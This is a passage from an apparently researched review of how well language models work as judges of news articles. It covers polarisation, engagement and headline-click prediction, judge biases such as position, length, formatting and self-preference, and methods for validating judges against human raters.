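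Naseem and colleagues conclude that large language models grasp the concepts behind polarisation better than they classify texts. The large models were better than the small trained models at identifying tactics and kinds of division, but often worse at classifying a text as polarised or not. For example, Gemma 3 scored 74 at identifying kinds of division in English texts, while the best small model scored 43.

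The comparison of concepts is doubtful, however, because the two groups of models seem to have been scored differently. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition that used the same collection. The winning system for identifying kinds of division in English was a version of Gemma 3 trained on the task, and it scored 53. An untrained Gemma 3 is unlikely to beat a trained one by 21 points. More likely, the untrained model's score also includes credit for correctly leaving a label off. For example, only 3.5% of the English texts were about religious division. A program that never used that label would get an F1 of 0 for it, but about 49 if correct "no" answers also counted. The finding that prompted models are often worse at the yes-or-no question still stands.

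The competition also shows how much training helps. The best English system scored 82.5 on the yes-or-no question, compared with just under 80 for the untrained Gemma 3. Scores for other languages ranged from 73 for Italian to 93 for Chinese. Identifying tactics remained difficult, and the best English score was 51. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt helped less than the POLAR paper suggests. The paper describes a rise from 41 to 74 for Urdu, but the 41 is from the small Qwen2.5 and the 74 is from GPT-4.1 Nano, which scored 72 without examples.

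Prompted models tended to call a text polarised only if it named two opposing groups, so they missed hostility that depends on background knowledge. In one post, the writer claims to have got a tan in the Turkish resort of Bodrum and not to wait in line at the hospital. All three annotators labelled it polarised because they recognised a complaint about privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. AI judges are therefore better at detecting open hostility than insinuation, which may be more common in newspapers.

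A polarisation score depends on how someone chooses to combine the labels, even when the labels are good. Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2026), in *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules*, used Llama 3.1 70B to label tweets about climate change and gun control. The labels covered each tweet's position, any hostility towards people who disagreed, and whether a reply agreed with the tweet it answered. Fixed rules then gave each exchange a score from 0 to 10. Hostile exchanges score 10 between allies who agree and 8 between opponents who disagree, while polite exchanges score 6 and 4 respectively. These rules make sense if the main worry is echo chambers, but a newspaper worried about insults would want different ones. The separate labels are more useful than the total because other people can combine them differently.

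### Effects on readers

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment that measured the divisive effect of posts separately from their hostility. A browser extension rearranged people's feeds on X for a week. Software identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. The researchers then measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, and found that changing the feeds altered it.

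This supports using hostility scores as a rough guide to the effect of a whole feed. It doesn't show how much a particular article divides its readers. To find that out, a newspaper could randomly show the article to some people and an unrelated one to others, then compare how their feelings change:

effect = change among those who read the article − change among those who didn't

If dislike of the other side rises by 3 points among people who read about Reed and by 1 point among people who read about the weather, the article's effect is 2 points. Researchers could check a judge's scores against many such measurements. High agreement with annotators on POLAR wouldn't be a substitute, because the annotators labelled texts and didn't report how reading them had changed their feelings.

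### Engagement as an impression

Engagement can mean how engaging people find an article or what they do with it, and the two can differ. People may sincerely say a report on the council's budget would hold their attention, then read about football instead. Measures of behaviour can also differ from each other, as when someone clicks on a sensational headline and leaves after four seconds. Clicks depend mainly on the headline, reading time depends more on the article, and shares depend partly on what people want their friends to see.

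AI judges have mixed results on engagement. GPT-4o mini's engagement scores for the *Times* articles correlated at 0.65 with one hired rater's, but Bavaresco and colleagues found low correlations between AI and human ratings of how engaging chatbots' replies were.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict a related feeling, arousal, which is how stirred up a reader feels. It used ratings that 291 people in the UK gave to 2,899 Facebook news posts. Given a post and a profile of one reader, models had to predict that reader's rating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.89 points on average, while a nine-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task was off by 0.75 points and predicted the exact rating 42% of the time. GPT-5.6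 Sol's greater general ability thus didn't make up for its lack of specific training. But these errors alone don't show that either model understood the readers, because giving everyone the same middling rating can also produce a small average error. Arousal also differs from engagement, since a post can stir readers up without making them want to read on.

### Predicting clicks and votes

Headline experiments are the clearest test of whether models can predict behaviour. In these A/B tests, a website randomly shows visitors different headlines for the same story and counts the clicks on each. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of them between 2013 and 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 of these to test whether models could pick the headline with the highest share of clicks.

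GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing, and GPT-4 was only slightly better, picking the winner in 38% to 40% of tests. A linear regression trained on the results of other tests did better, at 46.3%. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A version of Llama 3 trained on the results reached 46.9%. Yoganarasimhan also co-wrote the *New York Times* study, which relied on prompted models to score engagement.

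No judge could pick every winner, because luck decides many of these tests. An average headline in the collection was shown about 3,590 times and got about 48 clicks. The click count typically varies by about √48, or 7, by chance. A headline with a true click rate 10% higher than its rival's would get about 5 more clicks on average, and would still lose about three times in ten.

Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, reduced this problem by using only the 190 of 1,695 tests with a clear winner. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored each headline 30 times as a generic reader and 30 times as a panel of ten imaginary people with different demographic profiles. The table shows how often each method picked the winner in the 188 tests with complete data for each model.

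| Model | Generic reader | Ten imaginary people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.8% | 39.1% |

When prompted to judge as a generic reader, GPT-4.1 put about 67% of headline pairs in the right order (an average Kendall's tau of 0.345). With the imaginary panel it got about 54% right, and guessing would give 50%. The more detailed prompt therefore made the predictions worse. Gemini gave every headline the same average score in 51 of the 188 tests, so its scores couldn't be used to choose between headlines in those tests.

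These results show that models can predict clicks better than chance, but the models would probably be less useful to an editor than the results suggest. Tests with a clear winner are the easiest to predict, and an editor will often choose between options that are more evenly matched. Upworthy's results are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. The results can't show whether GPT-4.1 predicts clicks better than GPT-4, because the tests differ too much from those that Ye and colleagues used.

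As with percent agreement, a model can also look accurate just because one outcome is more common. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports experiments whose rules the researchers fixed in advance. They found that the early accuracy of their A/B-test judge came from this kind of imbalance. After they adjusted for it, two later versions did no better than chance. Human experts also performed at chance in a small comparison.

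*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) cites earlier research in which people predicted a post's popularity barely better than by guessing. An AI judge could therefore agree perfectly with human raters and still be bad at predicting clicks.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar results using votes. It collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, divided the answers to each question into four levels by votes, and asked models from four families to write an answer for each level. When asked for a more engaging answer, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real votes were more strongly related to emotion and memorable expression, and weakly negatively related to explicit reasoning.

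The researchers then used each model's answers to learn a rule for what makes an answer engaging, and applied it to real answers. Given four real answers, one from each level, the rules picked the one with the most votes between 24% and 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This test infers the models' ideas about engagement from their writing, not from scores they gave as judges. Votes are also an imperfect measure, because earlier answers have longer to collect them. But the result fits the earlier evidence on humour, where judges could detect features of a text but gave them the wrong weight. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for logic, emotion and expression had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 with human ratings, so it probably did not fail to recognise these features.

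Models trained on the relevant behaviour can do better than larger general ones. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), GPT-4.1 predicted the popularity of comments with 81% accuracy when given information about the video. BERTimbau, a much smaller model for Brazilian Portuguese, reached 88% from the comments alone.

Weak predictions can still help an editor get more clicks. Ye and colleagues propose a system that starts with a trained model's predictions and corrects them as real clicks arrive. In simulations with little traffic, it got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test. With more traffic, relying on the model alone did worse than running experiments, because the model's mistakes were never corrected.

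### Comparing versions of the same content

An AI judge that scores different articles can confuse the writing with the events. A murder sounds more dramatic than a change to bin collections, even if the reporter describes both soberly. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) avoids this by comparing texts with the same content. It aims to measure how boldly scientists describe their work, regardless of how good the results are.

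They took 8,485 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and extracted the methods and results from each. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts (short summaries) for every paper, each in a different style, from very cautious to visionary. GPT-4o compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one that made stronger claims. The Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into scores:

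P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Here π_A and π_B are the strengths of the two texts' styles. If A is twice as strong as B, it should win two-thirds of the time. Each text's score is the logarithm of its strength. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score, so the researchers assumed that extreme scores are unlikely, which keeps the scores finite.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, 42 people with computer-science degrees compared 69 pairs of abstracts. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 61 pairs (88.4%). But only 24 pairs included a scientist's original abstract. The other 45 compared two of the artificial styles, which may have been easier to tell apart. The scores were fairly stable. When the researchers split the 30 styles into two random halves and scored the papers with each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89.

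Comparing abstracts revealed differences that direct scoring missed. When a model rated exaggeration in each abstract from 1 to 10, most scores were 2 or 3. An extra point on the comparison scale was associated with about 25 more citations, after accounting for reviewers' ratings, research area and year, while an extra point on the direct scale was associated with 26 fewer. The two methods aren't quite comparable, because the direct prompt asked whether the claims went beyond the evidence, while the comparisons asked only which claims were stronger. The results also don't prove that bold writing attracts citations, since more ambitious research may lead to both.

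A newspaper could use the same design to measure hostility or dramatic style. A model would use the same facts to write several versions of the Harbour Street story, ranging from dry to furious, and a judge would place the published article among them. Measuring slant needs more care because slant often lies in the choice of facts. If the reporter left out air quality, versions based on the published article will leave it out too, and the comparison won't reveal the omission. The model would have to write the versions from the reporter's full notes.

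## Which biases distort automated scores, and do stronger models have less of them?

A bias is an error that pushes scores in a consistent direction. Researchers look for biases by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two texts, and checking whether the verdict changes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in language models used as judges, which favoured texts based on their position in the prompt, their length, or whether the judge had written them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews later studies that found many others, including a tendency to favour texts with fake references or rich formatting, which human raters also have.

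### Position in the prompt

Suppose a judge reads the two versions of the Harbour Street story and calls the first one more polarising. If we swap their order and it again picks the one shown first, it is choosing by position rather than content. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to one position, with every pair shown in both orders. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures understate the problem. If f₁ is the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever text comes first, and f₂ the share on which it picks whichever comes second, then without ties

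share of verdicts for the first text − 0.5 = (f₁ − f₂) / 2

Qwen's 19.2 points therefore mean that at least 38% of its verdicts depended on the order. A judge could flip often and still score zero if its flips went equally in both directions.

Judges flip more often when the choice is hard. Among 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. Position may therefore affect the verdict mostly when a judge can't tell which text is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* found some evidence for this inside four judges. A simple statistical model could predict whether a judge's verdict would change when the order was swapped, using the judge's internal signals while it read the pair in the first order.

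The direction of a model's position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, it picked the second text in 273 of the 329 pairs where order mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text in 794 of 908 such pairs and consistently picked the first in only one, yet its position bias in Norman and colleagues' study was a modest 4.1 points. A researcher who has checked a judge on chatbot answers therefore still doesn't know how it will treat news summaries.

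Some published estimates of bias are too high because researchers, to save money, may look only at the probabilities for the judge's first word instead of having it write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this shortcut with full replies on 924 pairs for which the judge didn't open with a verdict. The flip rate was 89.7% with the shortcut and 47.5% with full replies.

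Stronger judges usually flip their verdicts less often when the order of the answers is swapped. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model to between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax models, and that accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.96 across eight judges. Part of this correlation is arithmetic. When a pair has a correct answer, a flipped verdict is wrong in one of the two orders, so a judge that is right 95% of the time across both orders can flip on at most 10% of pairs. No such limit applies when judges are asked which of two articles is more engaging. Newer models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off had a position bias of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o.

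### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more information, so people often prefer them. A model that learns from those preferences can come to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and may do the same with headings, bullet points and confident wording.

Zhou and colleagues tested such shortcuts by rewriting pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained a misleading feature and the better one lost it. In one example, the wrong answer cites an invented book on numeric hierarchy to claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

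| Judge | Greater length | Attractive formatting | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% |

The stronger models resisted false authority well, but formatting still swayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than a fifth of cases. These percentages somewhat overstate the bias of good judges, because the edits also corrected some wrong verdicts. Across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude's 4,504 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

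Other researchers looked for a length bias and found little. Zhao and colleagues found that length no longer had a significant effect on their 20 judges after they excluded chatbots that wrote far less than the suggested 250 words. Norman and colleagues report that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.0103 for all 21 judges, and suggest that researchers no longer need to treat this bias as a main concern.

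Norman and colleagues' correlations with length are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even for judges that ignore length, so 21 values this close to zero are hard to explain. Better answers also tend to be longer, which should give even a fair judge a positive correlation. Pooling the two orders may have cancelled a real effect, for example if the calculation reversed the verdicts but not the lengths. Yang and colleagues tested length bias more directly by adding harmless padding to an answer. Stronger judges resisted the padding better but not completely, with its measured influence falling from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

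A correlation between score and length isn't always a bias. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), models wrote military planning briefs, and a judge checked them against lists of required points. The correlation between score and length was 0.70 without a word limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words. Longer briefs can earn more points by covering more of the list.

Formatting bias can be tested more clearly, because the same content can be shown with and without formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred the version with headings and lists to plain prose in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. The human figure is uncertain with so few pairs, but the judges' highest rates are well above its plausible range.

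### A judge's own writing

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. If Claude writes the better answer 70% of the time, an unbiased Claude should choose its own answer 70% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They measured how likely the judge was to choose it anyway. They then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and measured again. The difference is

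Δ = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

If a judge errs only because a question is hard, it will make both mistakes equally often, and Δ will be zero. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, such errors accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference on average. But their results for open-ended requests, with Qwen2.5 models as judges, show a surprising pattern.

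| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

More capable judges made fewer mistakes but favoured their own answers more. The smallest judge chose almost at random, so it couldn't favour its own answers. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but more than half of them disappeared when the worse answer came from another model instead of the judge itself.

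Differences in answer quality, rather than bias, could explain part of this increase. The researchers matched answers by whether they had lost, not by how badly. A large model's losing answers may be near misses while some of the replacements are poor, in which case even a fair judge would choose its own more often. The researchers also relied on three other AI models to decide which answers were worse.

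Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own work when writing style is removed. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated all the models' sets on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that hardly varied their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Some judges leaned towards their own sets and others away from them, which the average can hide.

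If self-preference disappears without prose, the prose may cause it. Two explanations are common in the literature that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews. A judge may recognise its own writing, or it may favour any text it finds predictable, which its own writing usually is. The second would also explain a preference for related models' writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and judges favoured answers from their model family by about the same amount. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

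Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found almost none of the same bias in judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None favoured its own family by more than 0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and most were slightly harder on their own family. Scoring against a checklist of specific pass-or-fail points may have limited the influence of taste, though *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites evidence that self-preference can persist even with objective rubrics.

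Cheng and colleagues ruled out GPT as a judge because of self-preference. But they were comparing journalists' originals with AI rewrites, and a judge from another company may still favour AI prose in general. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B gave every AI story the top score, although other companies' models had written them. None of the controls above would detect a general preference for AI prose, because they compare one AI model's work with another's.

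### The stated author or source

A text's stated origin can also bias a judge. Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had rated almost equally and labelled them as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same set scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this bias, and the set's actual origin had no significant effect. The ten included leading models from several companies, so capability apparently hadn't removed the bias.

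In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) gave four AI systems identical texts attributed to different authors, either a particular AI model or a person of a particular nationality. According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), agreement fell in all four systems when statements were attributed to "a person from China", with the largest drop in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%.

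Germani and Spitale call this anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* suggests instead that the models were responding to a mismatch between the author and the opinion, because a model wrote in its explanation that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position. But a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its score. Under either interpretation, the scores changed although the statement didn't. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they thought a politician from their own party had said them.

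A model may score a newspaper article partly on who published it. If the prompt mentions *The New York Times*, the model may give the article a higher score for slant because of what it has read about the paper. Hiding the name may not be enough, since the model may recognise a well-known article from its training data.

### Where judges put their scores

Biases between texts affect comparisons. Numerical scores have a further problem, which is that each judge uses the scale in its own way.

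Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. Yet their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. On four sets of English essays, the LLM judges' average strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of two trained human raters.

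Strictness doesn't improve steadily with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, which had been closer to the human scores. A newspaper that upgraded its judge between two surveys could therefore see its scores change greatly even if its articles hadn't. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one set of texts and among the harshest on another.

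Many judges also use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that had won a comparison usually scored above 8 out of 10, and the losers scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the winner a higher score 50.1% of the time, largely because of ties. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that other studies found scores crowded around the middle. The two judges that Chae and colleagues left out had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

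When judges crowd their scores toward the middle, good texts look worse than they are or bad ones look better. In Sunkavalli's study, the model judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of that gap comes from chance in the human scores, because an essay with a very high score often got a rater who scored it too generously. To check for this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with a second person's. The crowding remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

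The scoring scale in the prompt also affects how closely models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one side's scores are consistently higher. Agreement between the average student and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale, and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

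The best scale varied by task, and for MT-Bench's open-ended answers it was 0 to 10, so 0 to 5 may not suit everyone. The students also agreed least with one another on the ten-point scale, so people as well as models may have caused the dip. The overall figures overstate agreement on hard tasks because they pool them with easy ones. On the five-point scale, agreement was 0.905 for whether two sentences meant the same thing, but only 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

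A judge's scores on one scale may not match its own scores on another. Li and colleagues converted scores from three scales to a common range and found that the models' average agreement with themselves was about 0.96 for moral choices and 0.74 for MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, agreement was 0.48 for the weakest model, Mistral 7B, and 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Kim and colleagues found a likely reason in their study of unusual scales, which is that judges have favourite numbers. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, judges often answered 2.0. That converts to

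(2.0 − 1.3) / (2.04 − 1.3) = 0.95

or 95 out of 100. If a judge is equally fond of 1.0 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the same habit produces a score of 35. Nobody would choose such scales for a newspaper, but the habit shows that a judge doesn't first measure a quality precisely and then convert it to the requested range. Still, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the model, the scale and the detail of the prompt for judging sentiment and toxicity, and the model caused the most disagreement.

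### When criteria run together

AI judges, like people, show the halo effect. A teacher who likes an essay's argument, for example, may also give it a generous mark for spelling.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rankings had correlations above 0.93, so the five scores contained little more information than one. The researchers then tested how well the five scores explained the verdict:

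overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + ε

Here the βs are fixed weights and ε is whatever the five scores don't explain. The unexplained share of the variation was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On a second set of chatbots, letting the DeepSeek model reason before answering reduced its unexplained share from 87% to 71%.

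Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges often don't follow their own rubric. The prompt may explain part of the figures, because it told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge that gave most weight to correctness for a programming question and to style for a poem would be following its instructions, but a formula with fixed weights would count the difference as unexplained. This is unlikely to account for a figure as high as 90%. All four judges are also old models by now.

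People show the halo effect too. When Sunkavalli compared model judges with two trained people on the same English essays, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected person. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect in six inexpensive models, which suggests that much of it arises when a judge writes several scores in one reply.

This matters for Cheng and colleagues' finding that more engaging articles are also more polarising. Suppose readers score four articles for engagement and polarisation, and a judge gives the same scores but adds two points to both whenever the wording is dramatic.

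| Article | Readers: engagement | Readers: polarisation | Judge: engagement | Judge: polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin collections, dramatic wording | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Party funding, plain wording | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Lost dog, plain wording | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Street closure, dramatic wording | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

In the readers' scores, the correlation between engagement and polarisation is 0. In the judge's scores it is 0.5, and the judge has created all of it. If the two qualities really are related, the same habit inflates the relationship. Let ρ be their true correlation, give each a standard deviation of 1, and let the judge add the same unrelated impression, with a standard deviation of h, to both. The correlation between the scores becomes

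(ρ + h²) / (1 + h²)

With h = 0.7, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 rises to 0.53. A judge that is merely too generous doesn't cause this increase.

GPT-4o mini scored the *Times* articles for engagement and polarisation in separate prompts, which should weaken any halo effect. But separate prompts can't help if dramatic wording raises each score independently, as it does in the table.

### What greater capability changes

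Comparisons between weaker and stronger judges suggest that stronger models have less of some biases but not others. Stronger judges are much less swayed by position, padding and false authority. Judges seem to rely on these cues when they can't tell which text is better, and reasoning seems to help by making that easier to tell. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more consistent under every bias tested, by 5 to 12 percentage points on a difficult set of chat answers.

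The evidence that stronger models are less biased is much weaker for strictness, formatting preferences and the effect of author labels, and self-preference may even increase. A model can understand an article perfectly and still score it harshly or favor bullet points.

A benchmark with an answer key would miss most of these biases because its questions give them nothing to act on. MMLU-Pro doesn't ask a model to rate its own writing, use a ten-point scale or keep two criteria apart, and it doesn't name an author. Its multiple-choice options do have positions, but a model that knows the answer will usually choose it wherever it stands. Suppose a judge compares two texts and picks the first whenever

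(quality of first − quality of second) + 1 > 0

Suppose a model used as a judge adds 1 point to whichever option is listed first. If one option is better by 10 points, as when one answer is right and the other plainly wrong, this bias never changes the result. If two versions of an article differ by only 0.5 points, the judge always picks whichever is listed first. The same model can therefore get a perfect score on a test with right and wrong answers and be useless for comparing the two articles.

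A test of judging can miss a bias if it reports only accuracy. Villuri and colleagues studied a shortcut that changed the measured flip rate by 42 percentage points, but in seven of ten conditions it changed accuracy by less than one point. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that each matched human judgments on about 83% of ordinary pairs. When they added misleading features, one model changed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 23%.

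## How can a judge be validated for one quality, and its errors corrected?

To catch these biases, a test has to use the same quality, texts and prompt as the judge's actual task. Suppose the newspaper that covers Harbour Street wants a model to score its last 10,000 articles for polarisation. If the newspaper asks readers to rate a few hundred of them, it can measure how closely the judge's scores match the readers' and correct part of the judge's error.

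### Defining the quality and collecting ratings

The quality has to be defined first because the definition determines what counts as an error. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a guide for economists who label texts with AI, advises researchers to ask how they would measure a concept with unlimited time and money. The newspaper might answer that it would have a hundred subscribers read every article and rate, from 1 to 10, how much contempt it contains for one side of a public dispute, and would treat the average rating as the correct score. This definition settles questions that the word "polarising" leaves open. Contempt in a quotation counts, a polite but one-sided article scores low, and the typical subscriber sets the standard.

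The newspaper then draws articles at random and has several subscribers rate each one without seeing the judge's scores. An editor picking articles by hand would probably remember the furious and bland ones, and a judge that can tell those apart may still be useless for the ordinary articles in between.

The number of articles matters because a correlation calculated from a sample is uncertain. The usual way to work out the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to another scale, where its standard error depends only on the number of texts n:

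z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.65 gives z = 0.775. With 50 articles the standard error is 0.146, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.489 to 1.061. Converting both ends back to correlations gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.79.

| Articles rated | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
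| 983 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

With 50 articles, the judge's scores might account for anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of the variation in readers' ratings. Halving that range takes about four times as many articles, but more articles don't reduce the uncertainty about the raters. Cheng and colleagues' correlation of 0.65 for engagement came from nearly a thousand articles but only one hired rater, so it precisely measures GPT-4o mini's agreement with that person.

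The newspaper also needs a separate set of rated articles for trying out prompts. If it tries ten prompts on the same 50 articles and keeps the best, some of that prompt's lead over the others will be luck.

### Comparing the judge with another person

A correlation of 0.65 doesn't show whether the judge could replace a reader, because readers don't agree perfectly with one another either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another, and use the result to decide whether the judge can replace them. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

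The test leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate an article 7, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 5. With Ana left out, the judge's rating is closer than hers to Ben's and Chloe's. Over 100 articles, suppose the judge is closer on 25, Ana is closer on 27 and they tie on 48. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 73% of the articles, and she does at least as well as the judge on 75%.

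A judge costs much less than a reader, so the test lets it be slightly worse, by a margin ε. The judge passes against Ana if its shortfall is reliably smaller than ε:

t = (0.75 − 0.73 − ε) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the article-by-article differences, about 0.72, and n is 100. With a margin of ε = 0.2, t is −2.5 and the judge passes, but with ε = 0.1, t is −1.1 and it fails. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for a judge that would replace experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for online workers, whose time is cheaper. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests. Since the margin can decide the result, the newspaper should choose it before looking at any scores.

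They tried the test on ten collections with six models from 2024 or earlier. The task closest to ours was a set of yes-or-no questions about how articles frame climate change. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models passed against all four raters. No model passed on the quality of summaries when the prompt contained only instructions, but GPT-4o mini did when the prompt also included four summaries with human scores. Results also differed within a single collection. When the models judged emotional support for young people, all of them passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the ten aspects. A newspaper that validates a judge for contempt therefore can't assume the judge will also work for slant.

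The test can mislead when most texts get similar ratings. On the summaries, the small Mistral model ranked first, doing at least as well as a randomly chosen rater on 62% of texts, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. But Mistral's correlation with people's ratings was 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. A judge that gives nearly every text the most common score will usually be close to people's ratings, even if it can't tell good texts from bad. Calderon and colleagues attribute the anomaly partly to this imbalance in ratings and offer a modified test to address it.

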